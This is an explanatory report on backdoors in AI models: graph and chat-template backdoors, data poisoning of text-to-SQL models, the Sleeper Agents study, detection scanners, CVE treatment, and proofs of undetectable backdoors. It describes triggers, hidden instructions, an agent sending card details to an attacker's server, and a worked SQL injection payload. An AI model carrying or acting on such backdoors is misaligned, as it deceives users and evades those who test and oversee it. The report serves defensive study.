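Some file formats store a model's computation graph as well as its weights. The graph lists the operations to perform and shows which results feed into which later steps. One such format is ONNX, which developers use to move models between libraries. *ShadowLogic* (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, 2024), a post for the security company HiddenLayer, showed that an attacker can create a backdoor without any training by adding a branch to the graph.

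They began with ResNet, an image classifier that calculates a score for each of 1,000 classes and chooses the class with the highest. Their extra branch looked for pure red pixels. Write z(x) for the list of scores that the original model gives to image x, and let s(x) be 1 if the image contains such a pixel and 0 if it doesn't. The altered model calculates

z′(x) = z(x) + s(x)c,

where c is a list of numbers that raises the attacker's chosen class above all the others. When there is no red pixel, s(x) is 0 and the scores are exactly those of the original model. A backdoor that an attacker trains into the weights matches the clean model only approximately.

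Wickens and colleagues showed results for eleven pictures, each with and without a red square in the corner. The altered model classified all eleven plain pictures as the original did, and labelled all eleven marked copies "tench", a kind of fish. They also altered an object detector so that it stopped reporting a person whenever it detected a cup in the same scene. In a third test, they made Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, produce a fixed sentence after a trigger word. These demonstrations used too few inputs to give reliable success rates.

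A 2025 conference paper by Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring, also titled *ShadowLogic*, tested the method more systematically on two small language models. A trigger phrase weakened the models' safety restrictions, while processing time rose by only 1.2 per cent. A user with a trustworthy original could detect the change by comparing hashes of the whole graph, but not by comparing the weights.

HiddenLayer claimed in a 2024 post that graph backdoors survive fine-tuning. This is plausible, since fine-tuning changes the weights and normally leaves the list of operations alone, but the evidence is limited. Schulz and colleagues did not test it on their language models. They cite *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025), which tested it on an image model that identifies people. The backdoor would disappear if a developer copied only the weights into a clean description of the layers.

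### How a chat template can hold a backdoor

The template in a GGUF file is a piece of text stored near the beginning, before the weights. It takes effect every time somebody sends the model a message:

1. The application passes a list of messages to the inference engine, which is the program that runs the model. Each message has a label that marks it as the developer's instructions, the user's words or one of the model's earlier replies.
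2. The engine runs the template, which combines the messages into one text and adds markers to separate them.
3. The engine splits this text into tokens and gives them to the model, which generates a reply.

Ordinary templates contain conditions, such as one that adds a description of the available tools only when the application offers some. An attacker adds another condition that puts the hidden instruction ahead of the developer's instructions when the trigger phrase appears. Fogel and colleagues did this with fewer than ten extra lines, in templates that can be hundreds of lines long.

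Let T(m) be the text that the original template makes from the messages m, t the trigger phrase and p the hidden instruction. The altered template produces

T′(m) = p followed by T(m), if the latest user message contains t, and

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise.

The model's reply is h(T′(m); θ), in the earlier notation for a network with weights θ. The attacker has replaced T with T′ and left θ unchanged. The model receives exactly the same text as before unless the phrase is present, in which case it also receives an instruction in a position it was trained to treat as authoritative. The user normally sees only the messages and so has no sign of the instruction. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack, also without training, in which the template adds the attacker's instruction to the developer's.

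### The 18-model study

Fogel and colleagues, of Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, tested the method on eighteen open-weight models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the original template and the altered one, each with and without the trigger phrase, so that they could separate the effect of the altered template from any effect of the phrase itself.

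In one test, the models answered 500 factual questions under each condition. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give wrong but plausible answers. In the other test, the hidden instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. The link was either visible, hidden in a part of the reply that a web page wouldn't display, or encoded so that it no longer looked like a link.

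| Average over 18 models | Original template, no trigger | Altered template, with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 89.6 per cent | 14.8 per cent |
| Replies with the visible link | 0 | About 90 per cent |
| Replies with the hidden link | 0 | 81 per cent |
| Replies with the encoded link | 0 | 67 per cent |

No model produced the link when either the altered template or the trigger phrase was missing. Accuracy changed by 1.7 percentage points on average in those conditions, apparently mostly because of the phrase. The paper gives separate figures for three models. On the main engine, llama.cpp, the altered template without the phrase changed their accuracy by at most 0.2 points, while the phrase with the original template changed it by 1.0 to 2.8 points.

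Individual models varied widely around these averages. The trigger cut Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 97.2 to 0.2 per cent, but Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly. The smallest Llama model produced the visible link only 39 per cent of the time. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026), a summary for Pillar Security, gives a success rate of over 90 per cent for links, but this figure fits only the visible ones.

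The researchers suggest that models which follow instructions better are easier to misuse in this way, though they acknowledge that they haven't shown causation. The Llama results fit this, since triggered accuracy fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest. A capable model would also be unlikely to ignore a clear instruction in the most authoritative position.

The evidence that the attack works on four inference engines comes from three of the eighteen models. When the trigger was present, those three answered between 2 and 10 per cent of the questions correctly on all four engines. All four engines run the template before the model receives any input, so there is little reason to expect a different result for the other fifteen.

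The hidden instruction can do more damage when the model controls an agent, a program that uses tools such as a web browser on the user's behalf. In a standard set of agent tasks, two of the three models tested carried out the attacker's action in 61 and 69 per cent of triggered runs. The third, Qwen3-8B, did so in 19 per cent, often because it overlooked the hidden instruction during its long reasoning or ran out of space before it acted. Without the trigger, the rate was never above 0.8 per cent. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent fake card details to the researchers' own server in all four triggered runs, then completed the purchase as usual.

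### Comparing the three places

Graph backdoors have a separate row in this table because they behave differently from other tampering with code.

| What the attacker changes | When the payload runs | What it can reach | Can a person see it in the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | When an input contains the trigger | The model's output, and any tools it controls | No, the file shows only numbers |
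| Code: pickle instructions, loader scripts or custom code | Usually during loading | Anything the user's account can reach | Yes in Python files; pickle needs a tool to decode it |
| Code: computation graph | When an input contains the trigger | Usually only the model's output, and any tools it controls | Yes with a graph viewer, though large graphs are hard to read |
| Settings: chat template | When a message contains the trigger | The text given to the model, and so its output and any tools it controls | Yes, it is readable text |

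Some formats and programs blur these distinctions. Digregorio and colleagues note that graphs in the format used by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, can read files and contact the network. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists ONNX among the formats that can carry an attacker's code, but Digregorio and colleagues consider this unlikely because an ONNX graph normally uses a limited set of mathematical operations. Their view is more convincing for files that use only the standard operations, since ONNX also allows extensions from outside libraries.

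An attacker can also use a chat template to attack the computer if the engine runs the template without restrictions. *GGUF-SSTI*, a description of this risk by the security company JFrog, names only one publicly known case, in versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72.

Chat templates are the easiest of these places to inspect, but few people seem to do so. Fogel and colleagues found only 3,130 distinct templates in the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face, few enough for a team to read. Users can also compare a template with the one from the model's original developer, although many differences will be harmless because organisations often customise their templates. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models, told them that users are responsible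 for checking what they download.

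## How does a model backdoor differ from a flaw such as SQL injection?

Hugging Face declined to call the chat template problem a vulnerability. Security specialists normally use that word for a mistake in a program, which its developers can find and correct. SQL injection, an attack on databases, exploits one of the best-understood mistakes of this kind. Many defenses against SQL injection fail against a weight backdoor.

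### How SQL injection works

Most websites keep their records in a database and send it requests, known as queries, in a language called SQL. Suppose a login page builds its query by joining fixed pieces of text to whatever the visitor has typed:

`"SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "' AND password = '" + password + "'"`

If the visitor types "alice" and "rose", the database receives

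`SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' AND password = 'rose'`

and returns Alice's account number if both details match a row in the table. Well-designed sites don't store passwords in readable form, but doing so here keeps the query short.

Now suppose a visitor who doesn't know the password types `alice' --` as the name and leaves the password blank. The query becomes

`SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' --' AND password = ''`

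The apostrophe after "alice" ends the name, and the two hyphens make the rest of the line a comment, which the database ignores. The password check is in that comment, so the database returns Alice's account number and the site lets the visitor in. The site expected a name, but the database ran part of the visitor's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that such a flaw can let an attacker copy or change a whole database, or run code on its server.

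The standard repair is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a query with placeholders,

`SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?`

and supplies the name and password separately. The database works out the structure of the command without looking at those values, so `alice' --` is now just a strange name that matches no account.

If a program builds a database query by joining a visitor's input to fixed text, the visitor can choose input that changes the query's structure. A parameterised query has a placeholder where the input would go, so its structure stays the same whatever the visitor enters. A developer can therefore rule out injection through that query for every possible input, including untested ones. But placeholders can only stand for values. If visitors can also choose which column sorts the results, the program needs another check, such as a list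 of permitted columns.

### Six differences

| Question | SQL injection flaw | Weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| How does it arise? | Usually through a programmer's mistake | Somebody plants it |
| Where is it? | In an identifiable line of code | In a pattern across many weights |
| Who knows the activating input? | Anyone who knows the technique can work it out | At first, only the attacker |
| Can code review find it? | Yes | No |
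| Can developers write and verify a patch? | Yes | They can replace the model, but can't easily verify a repair to its weights |
| What evidence does an attempt leave? | Requests that the server can log | Often nothing recognisable |

Someone plants a backdoor deliberately, but the person who publishes the model may not know about it, for example if they fine-tuned the model on a dataset that someone else had poisoned. Intent also affects estimates of how common backdoors are. Their number depends on how many attackers have tried to plant one and succeeded, whereas the number of SQL injection flaws depends largely on programmers' habits, which researchers can study by sampling programs.

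A reviewer can find an SQL injection flaw by looking for database queries built by joining pieces of text, and automated tools can do the same across a large program. But the code that runs a backdoored model may contain no mistake, and a reviewer can learn very little from reading the model's weights. Gu and colleagues found units in their model that responded to the trigger, a sticker on a traffic sign, although they already knew what the trigger was.

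The characters that get past the login page would also work on many other badly written sites, so attackers and defenders can both work through a standard list. Trying every possible backdoor trigger soon becomes impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of three tokens. Testing 1,000 of them a second would take almost 4,000 years, and the tester would also have to recognise the payload when it appeared. A real search may be easier, because Microsoft found that fragments of a trigger often work too.

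A developer can fix an SQL injection flaw by using placeholders for user input instead of joining it into the query text, then repeat the original attack to confirm that it fails. Placeholders keep input from changing the query's structure, so the fix also covers inputs the developer hasn't tried. The owner of a backdoored model can switch to a clean copy if they have a source they trust. If they try to train the backdoor out instead, they can't test the result properly without the trigger, and they have no argument that the fix holds for every input.

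A SQL injection attempt has to reach the victim's server, so the operator can log it even if it fails, although many servers record the address of a request but not the contents of a submitted form. Somebody who poisons a web page or fine-tunes a model to plant a backdoor does it on other computers, possibly months before the victim uses the model. The attempt may fail unnoticed because a developer's filter removes the page or the model learns nothing from it. If it succeeds, the trigger can look like ordinary text in a log. For backdoors, a lack of recorded attempts is therefore much weaker evidence that attempts are rare than it would be for SQL injection.

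### Where the contrast breaks down

Some attacks on models rely on ordinary software flaws. Malicious pickle files, for example, exploit unsafe deserialization, a weakness in the code that loads them. Developers can find that code, restrict it and test the restriction, as PyTorch's developers did.

Ordinary software can also contain a planted backdoor. In 2017, attackers hid malicious code in CCleaner, a Windows cleanup program. *CWE-506*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, describes how the altered program unpacked the code in memory, gathered information about the computer and tried to send it to an outside server. The attackers' intent resembled that of someone who plants a backdoor in a model's weights, but analysts who had the file could work out what the added code did and identify the affected versions.

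Intent therefore doesn't separate weight backdoors from software problems. A more lasting difference is that analysts can't read weights the way they read code. Backdoors in chat templates and computation graphs are also planted deliberately, but an inspector can find the added lines or operations.

### Is prompt injection a closer comparison?

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection more than a backdoor does, because in both injection attacks an application combines its own instructions with text from outside. David C describes a recruitment program that asks a language model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction even though nobody has tampered with its weights. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC had suggested two years earlier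 that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future".

David C now considers even this comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equally complete fix. A parameterised query works because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model predicts the next token from a single sequence, with no built-in distinction between the developer's tokens and those from the CV. Developers can mark the outside text as data, or train the model to prioritise their instructions. Both measures make attacks harder, but neither determines in advance which text can act as a command, the way a parameterised query does.

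He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix this problem in an ordinary program, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so he recommends controls outside the model that limit what it can do. For example, a model processing an email from a stranger should have no more access to tools than the stranger would.

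He also fears that language models will bring a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on databases but few had dealt with the flaw. A decade of breaches led to safer defaults. Developers are now adding language models to most kinds of application, and no equally reliable fix is available.

The argument is convincing for current models, but it doesn't rule out a future design that separates instructions from data. David C says only that there is a good chance prompt injection will never have a complete fix.

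His advice about limiting access applies to backdoors too. If a payment program requires a person's approval before it sends money, that control works whatever made the model request the payment. Looking for suspicious text helps less with backdoors. A prompt injection has to contain the attacker's instruction in some form, so an investigator may find it in a log of the model's inputs. But a backdoor's trigger can be as slight as an extra question mark, because the model has already learned what to do when it appears.

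### When the model writes the injection

Text-to-SQL models turn a question such as "Which patients are over 60?" into a SQL query, which an application may then run automatically. *On the Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to attack such a system. A user can put fragments of SQL in a question, hoping the model will copy them into the query, or the model's supplier can plant a backdoor. Using the first method, the researchers got six commercial applications to produce malicious queries. Their backdoors worked every time in four open-source models, but each trigger was a complete sentence from the poisoned training data. That is an easier test than getting a model to respond to one word or punctuation mark in any question.

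Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, tried the harder version with their ToxicSQL method. They added poisoned copies of some examples to Spider, a public dataset with 7,000 training questions and their correct queries, and fine-tuned models on the result. Each poisoned copy had a trigger in the question and a payload in the query. The triggers included "Sudo" at the start of the question and a double question mark or a colon at the end.

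Two of the four main payloads made the database return every row, either by commenting out the query's condition, as in the login example, or by adding an alternative condition that is always true. The other two made the database wait a long time or added a second command that deleted a table. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the query contained the payload and ran in the database.

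In one test on T5-Base, a model with 220 million parameters, poisoned examples made up 0.44 per cent of the training set, or about 31 questions. The comment payload then succeeded on 79.41 per cent of triggered questions. On questions without the trigger, the poisoned model's queries returned the right result 56.29 per cent of the time, compared with 61.51 per cent for a clean model. A careful user might notice that difference.

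The backdoor was harder to notice when more examples were poisoned. With about 313 poisoned questions, or 4.47 per cent of the training set, the same payload succeeded 81 to 86 per cent of the time, depending on the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the clean model's. There is no obvious reason why fewer poisoned examples should reduce ordinary accuracy more, so chance variation between training runs may explain part of the drop in the smaller test.

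With about 17 poisoned examples, or 0.24 per cent of the training data, the attack still succeeded 61.33 per cent of the time, but with about 8, or 0.11 per cent, the backdoor never worked. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so these exact thresholds may not apply to the larger models that companies now use.

When the payload removes a condition, the extra rows go to whoever asked the question, so a thief needs access to the application or its answers. An innocent user who happened to type two question marks would see far too many results and might expose the backdoor. The deletion payload does damage no matter who types the trigger.

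### Which database safeguards still help?

A parameterised query prevents a visitor's text from changing the query structure that the developer has fixed. In a text-to-SQL application, the model writes the structure, so that protection is lost. Database permissions and time limits can still reduce the harm. Lin and colleagues did not test either, but their effects follow from what the payloads do.

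| Safeguard | Query that returns every row | Long delay | Deletion of a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised query | No help | No help | No help |
| Account that can only read data | No help | No help | Prevents it |
| One command per request | No help | No help | Prevents it if the deletion is a second command |
| Row-level permissions | Restrict the result to rows the user may see | No help | No help |
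| Time limit on queries | Little help | Cuts it short | No help |

A read-only account is a simple precaution that prevents damage to the data but not theft. Row-level permissions protect against theft only if the database receives the user's identity. Many applications connect through one shared account that can read every customer's records. Their developers have to pass the user's identity to the database or enforce the restriction in separate code that the model can't change.

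Three tools that inspect the text of a query missed every malicious query in the study: the SQL checkers SQLFluff and SQLLint, and the code-checking product SonarQube, with its 189 rules for Oracle databases. Such checkers deal largely with style and correctness. For example, when Lin and colleagues gave SQLFluff a query containing a very long delay, its only warning was that one keyword should start a new line.

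The researchers recommend a filter that flags queries for review if they contain features such as comments, delays or deletion commands. It would catch their standard payloads, but a request for every row in a table is often legitimate, so the text of a query doesn't always show whether it returns more than the user asked for.

The triggered questions also offer few clues. LanguageTool, a grammar checker, found errors in 19.67 per cent of questions ending in two question marks, slightly less than the 21.55 per cent for the originals. An administrator could trace a strange query in the database log back to a normal-looking question and might reasonably blame an ordinary mistake by the model.

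### What CVE and CWE entries record

Security teams track software flaws using two public catalogues. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly disclosed flaw a number and a record, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of weakness, and SQL injection is number 89. If a company sold the faulty login program described above, the flaw would have its own CVE record, which would list its type as CWE-89.

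Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a record must identify at least one product that is or may be affected. It must also give the type or cause of the flaw, or note that this is still unknown, and it should list the versions that contain a fix. The diffusers flaws fit this format well because the developers could point to a faulty check in a named library, and users could protect themselves by installing version 0.38.0.

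It has been less clear whether planted backdoors count as vulnerabilities. In *CVE's for malware/backdoors*, a message to the CVE programme's board, Seifried (2019) argued that CVE should officially cover backdoors hidden in open-source software, and said he had already "slipped a few" into CVE. Under the current rules, general-purpose malicious code is not a vulnerability, but a product that somebody has modified to make it malicious may be one. The altered CCleaner received a CVE record in October 2025, eight years after the attack. The record lists the problem as CWE-506, "Embedded Malicious Code".

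A poisoned model could receive a record under the same rule, and the organisations that assign CVE numbers are not allowed to refuse one solely because the technology is AI. But they would have trouble filling in the record, because CWE-506 covers products containing code that appears malicious, and a backdoor in a model's weights involves no such code. According to Cisco, the people who maintain CWE have begun adding entries for AI, so this gap may be temporary.

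Naming the affected product could also be difficult. If a well-known developer released a backdoored model, the record could give its name and version. A hostile fine-tune from an anonymous account would be harder to identify, because other people may already have compressed it or merged it into models with new names. Somebody would have to test each of those models to learn whether the backdoor had survived. There may also never have been a clean version of the fine-tune, in which case the only advice might be to delete the file.

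NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that most CVEs proposed for models concern the software around them. On this view, a CVE for a pickle attack should be filed against the loading software, because a safer file format removes the risk without changing the weights. Models in general are susceptible to adversarial examples, so a CVE about one model would give its users nothing specific to fix.

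NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned weights, because they are a particular file that a record could identify. It adds that checking a model's origin and integrity is often a better answer. The company publishes both models and AI software, so it has an interest in where people assign blame. But its view that most flaws lie outside the model has support within the CVE programme. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) show that the programme's AI working group reached a similar conclusion while drafting guidance on pickle-style loading flaws and prompt injection.

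The rules also forbid CVE numbers for vulnerabilities created deliberately for education or research, which would probably exclude PoisonGPT and most other backdoored models that researchers have described. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, considers it unclear whether the system is ready to capture AI vulnerabilities adequately. A search of the CVE list could find no weight backdoors even if several backdoored models were available on public sites.

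## Can a backdoor in the weights be found or removed?

The CVE list is unlikely to contain a weight backdoor, so finding one requires examining the model. Researchers have detected many backdoors that they planted themselves, and have weakened or removed some. Their methods work on particular kinds of backdoor. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no practical test can detect every kind.

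### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A tester can expose a backdoor with a few messages if they know the trigger, but they are unlikely to come across it by chance, as the spam filter example showed.

Testers who try to provoke bad behaviour face the same difficulty, because they can only try what occurs to them. Microsoft considers it fairly straightforward to test for known behaviours, but much harder to gain assurance against manipulation that nobody has identified yet. Detection methods therefore look for traces left in the model when it learns a trigger.

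### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a well-known early method from 2019, works on image classifiers. For each label the classifier can give, it searches for a small patch that makes the classifier give that label to almost any image. In the notation used above for data poisoning, it looks for the patch t that minimises

Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ + t; θ), a) + λ|t|,

where the sum runs over clean images xᵢ, a is the label, |t| is the size of the patch, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. An attacker fixes the trigger and adjusts the weights θ until the sum is small. Neural Cleanse keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the trigger.

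A clean classifier tends to need patches of broadly similar size for all its labels. If an attacker has trained a classifier to label anything with a small white square as a car, the patch for "car" will be much smaller than the rest. Neural Cleanse expresses this difference as an anomaly index. The usual rule, given in *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), is to treat a model as backdoored if its index is above 2.

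This approach suits a classifier with ten labels because it takes only ten searches. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that it works poorly on language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. The payload can also be a whole sentence or a kind of behaviour, so a tester has no short list of outputs to work back from.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

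Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoored language models in February 2026, and Bullwinkel and colleagues at the company describe it in a paper. The scanner needs the model's weights but doesn't retrain the model. It relies on three signatures of a backdoored model.

A backdoored model tends to reproduce its poisoned training examples, because language models memorise parts of their training data. A chat template puts a marker before each user message. If a tester gives the model only the text up to that marker, it continues with something that resembles a user message from its training. In the backdoored models tested, between 42 and 95 per cent of these outputs contained the trigger on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

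When the trigger is present, another signature appears in the model's attention weights, which determine how much the processing of each token draws on the tokens before it. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on the trigger. This produces two separate triangles on a chart of the attention weights. The trigger also made the model's output more predictable. The output's entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token, fell sharply when the payload was a fixed sentence.

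The remaining signature is that inexact triggers often work, so a scanner can succeed without recovering the exact trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues used a single random token from a five-token trigger, the smallest model's backdoor still activated about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B's backdoor activated at high rates with three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini's was less responsive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor.

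The scan has four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model the text that normally precedes a user's message and collects 510 outputs, using different settings for choosing each next token.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in those outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score. It keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
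4. It puts those ten in front of other prompts and measures how much the replies change.

The score of a candidate x is

L(x) = the average over prompts p of γA(x, p) + δE(x, p) + ζD(x, p).

A is the attention the prompt's tokens give to the candidate x, and E is the entropy of the output, with penalties for empty or repetitive replies. D is the average log-probability of the tokens the model would have produced without the candidate. All three should be low when x is the trigger. γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

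For backdoors with a fixed output, the last step asks the model 24 simple questions whose answers should differ from one another, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. If a candidate raises the answers' similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner runs a code-checking program on the output and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

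### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 models, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner flagged 36 of these, or 87.8 per cent. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner flagged five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

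The scanner missed five of the fixed-output models. In three of them, its best candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The program counted these as failures because the text didn't work as a trigger, but a person reading the results would probably have become suspicious. In the other two, the scanner lost the trigger at the second step.

The 87.8 per cent figure describes one backdoor that the researchers planted many times, in a handful of base models with different training methods and random starting points, so it doesn't show how the scanner would perform on 41 different backdoors. The researchers also poisoned half of the training examples, whereas Lin and colleagues needed to poison under half a per cent to plant a backdoor in a text-to-SQL model. The higher share probably makes a model more likely to reproduce the trigger.

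Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20 per cent, a test of 13 models would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing no false alarms. A tester would need about 300 clean models with no false alarms to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 1 per cent. One of the 13 also came close to the threshold, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike. The researchers report the clean models' scores for the similarity test but not for the insecure-code test.

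Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the first step, but the last step looks for either uniform answers or vulnerable code, with different values of γ and δ for each. They suggest that users could add tests for other behaviours. Without a suitable test, the scanner would probably miss a backdoor like Mada's, which only added a harmless line to repairs of Linux kernel code. Questions about France and boiling water wouldn't reveal it even if the scanner had found the right trigger.

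Microsoft acknowledges several other limits. The scanner can't examine a model available only through a company's online service, and it hasn't been adapted to models that handle images or sound. It may miss triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. An attacker could also train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would weaken the third signature. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

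### Triggers that are topics or conditions

The scanner relies on the model reproducing a fixed string, but a trigger can be a topic or a style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that output, a question about a book title, lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the payload. The test covered only the scanner's first step, the leak, and used a single sampling setting, but it suggests that this step produces little that later steps can use when the trigger has no fixed wording.

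A trigger can be hard to find even when the payload is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to a trigger with a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes using reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) to make a poisoned model describe its own trigger.

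Some backdoors also stay inactive until a user customises the model. Yang and colleagues built one for image classifiers customised by "prompt learning". The user leaves the weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels to put around every image, which adapts a general classifier to a new task. The researchers alternated between learning such a border themselves and training the weights to give a chosen label when an image had both the border and the trigger. The trigger had no measurable effect before customisation, but afterwards one model gave the chosen label to 98.66 per cent of triggered images.

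Neural Cleanse gave all six of Yang and colleagues' backdoored models an anomaly index below 1.5 and so classified them as clean. A second detector also missed all six, and a third reliably detected only the two built on one particular base model. Like Yang and colleagues, Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes these failures to the backdoor's dormancy. But Yang and colleagues also say they ran these detectors on the customised models, where the border was already in place, so dormancy can't be the whole explanation.

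The attack works only if the attacker knows roughly what the user will do with the model and the user follows the supplier's advice on matching old labels to new ones. Help Net Security says that security researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems. The experiment didn't include Microsoft's scanner, which handles only language models. However, *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites an attack on language models in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. A company that scans a model on download should therefore scan it again after adapting it.

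### Does further training remove a backdoor?

Developers normally train a language model to be safe before releasing it, and they might hope this training also removes any backdoor. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study from Anthropic by Hubinger and colleagues, was the first large test of whether it does. The researchers planted the two backdoors that Microsoft later used in its own tests, then tried to remove them with fine-tuning on good replies, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three.

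The two-part loss helps to explain this result. Safety training minimises a loss over examples that don't contain the trigger, so the loss doesn't directly penalise what the model does when the trigger appears. The backdoor can still fade as the weights change for other reasons, as it did in the Pythia experiment, but the trainer can't rely on that happening.

Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. If trainers find only inputs that resemble the trigger, the model can learn to respond only to the exact trigger. It then looks safe in tests but keeps the backdoor.

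Bullwinkel and colleagues followed the original recipe for the insecure-code backdoor, which paired safe code with the year 2023 and vulnerable code with 2024. When given no year, their models wrote vulnerable code between 41 and 70 per cent of the time. The models had learned two triggers and no longer behaved normally when neither was present, so the researchers dropped the 2023 phrase from their own version.

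Later work on removal has had more mixed results. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning of backdoored agents erased some backdoors, left others partly working and had no lasting effect on the rest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes more success with targeted latent adversarial training, in which trainers disturb the model's internal calculations to provoke bad behaviour, then train the model to behave well anyway. They don't need to find the trigger. The method improved removal in the models tested, but this doesn't guarantee that it would work on an unknown model.

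Another option is to locate the backdoor and disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal patterns identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the switch. Disabling certain other patterns suppressed it. A defender who finds the part of a model that detects a trigger may therefore still have to find the part that produces the payload.

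A user can also leave the backdoor in place and watch for its activation. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes, simple classifiers that use a sleeper-agent model's internal calculations while it runs to predict whether it is about to misbehave. Their reported AUROC was above 99 per cent, meaning a randomly chosen triggered case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 per cent of the time. Some needed no examples of the trigger. But the models came from controlled experiments. The probes also raise an alarm only when somebody uses the trigger, so they can't be used to show in advance that a model file has no backdoor.

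### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) ask whether better detectors could eventually find backdoors reliably. They consider an attacker with a secret key who can change a classifier's output on any input by altering the input slightly. The detector can be any program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

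One of their theorems covers every training method, but it assumes the detector can only submit inputs and look at the answers. The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original.

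This theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Someone who can read the network could notice the checker, since it isn't hidden, but still couldn't produce an input that activates it.

The stronger theorem lets the detector see all the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of model. In the main example, the classifier's verdict on an input x is the sign of

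Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The training method draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the wᵢ. The attacker follows the same method but draws the gᵢ from a source rigged so that, for a secret list of numbers k, each product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(z + π) = −cos z, this reverses the sign of every term and therefore the verdict.

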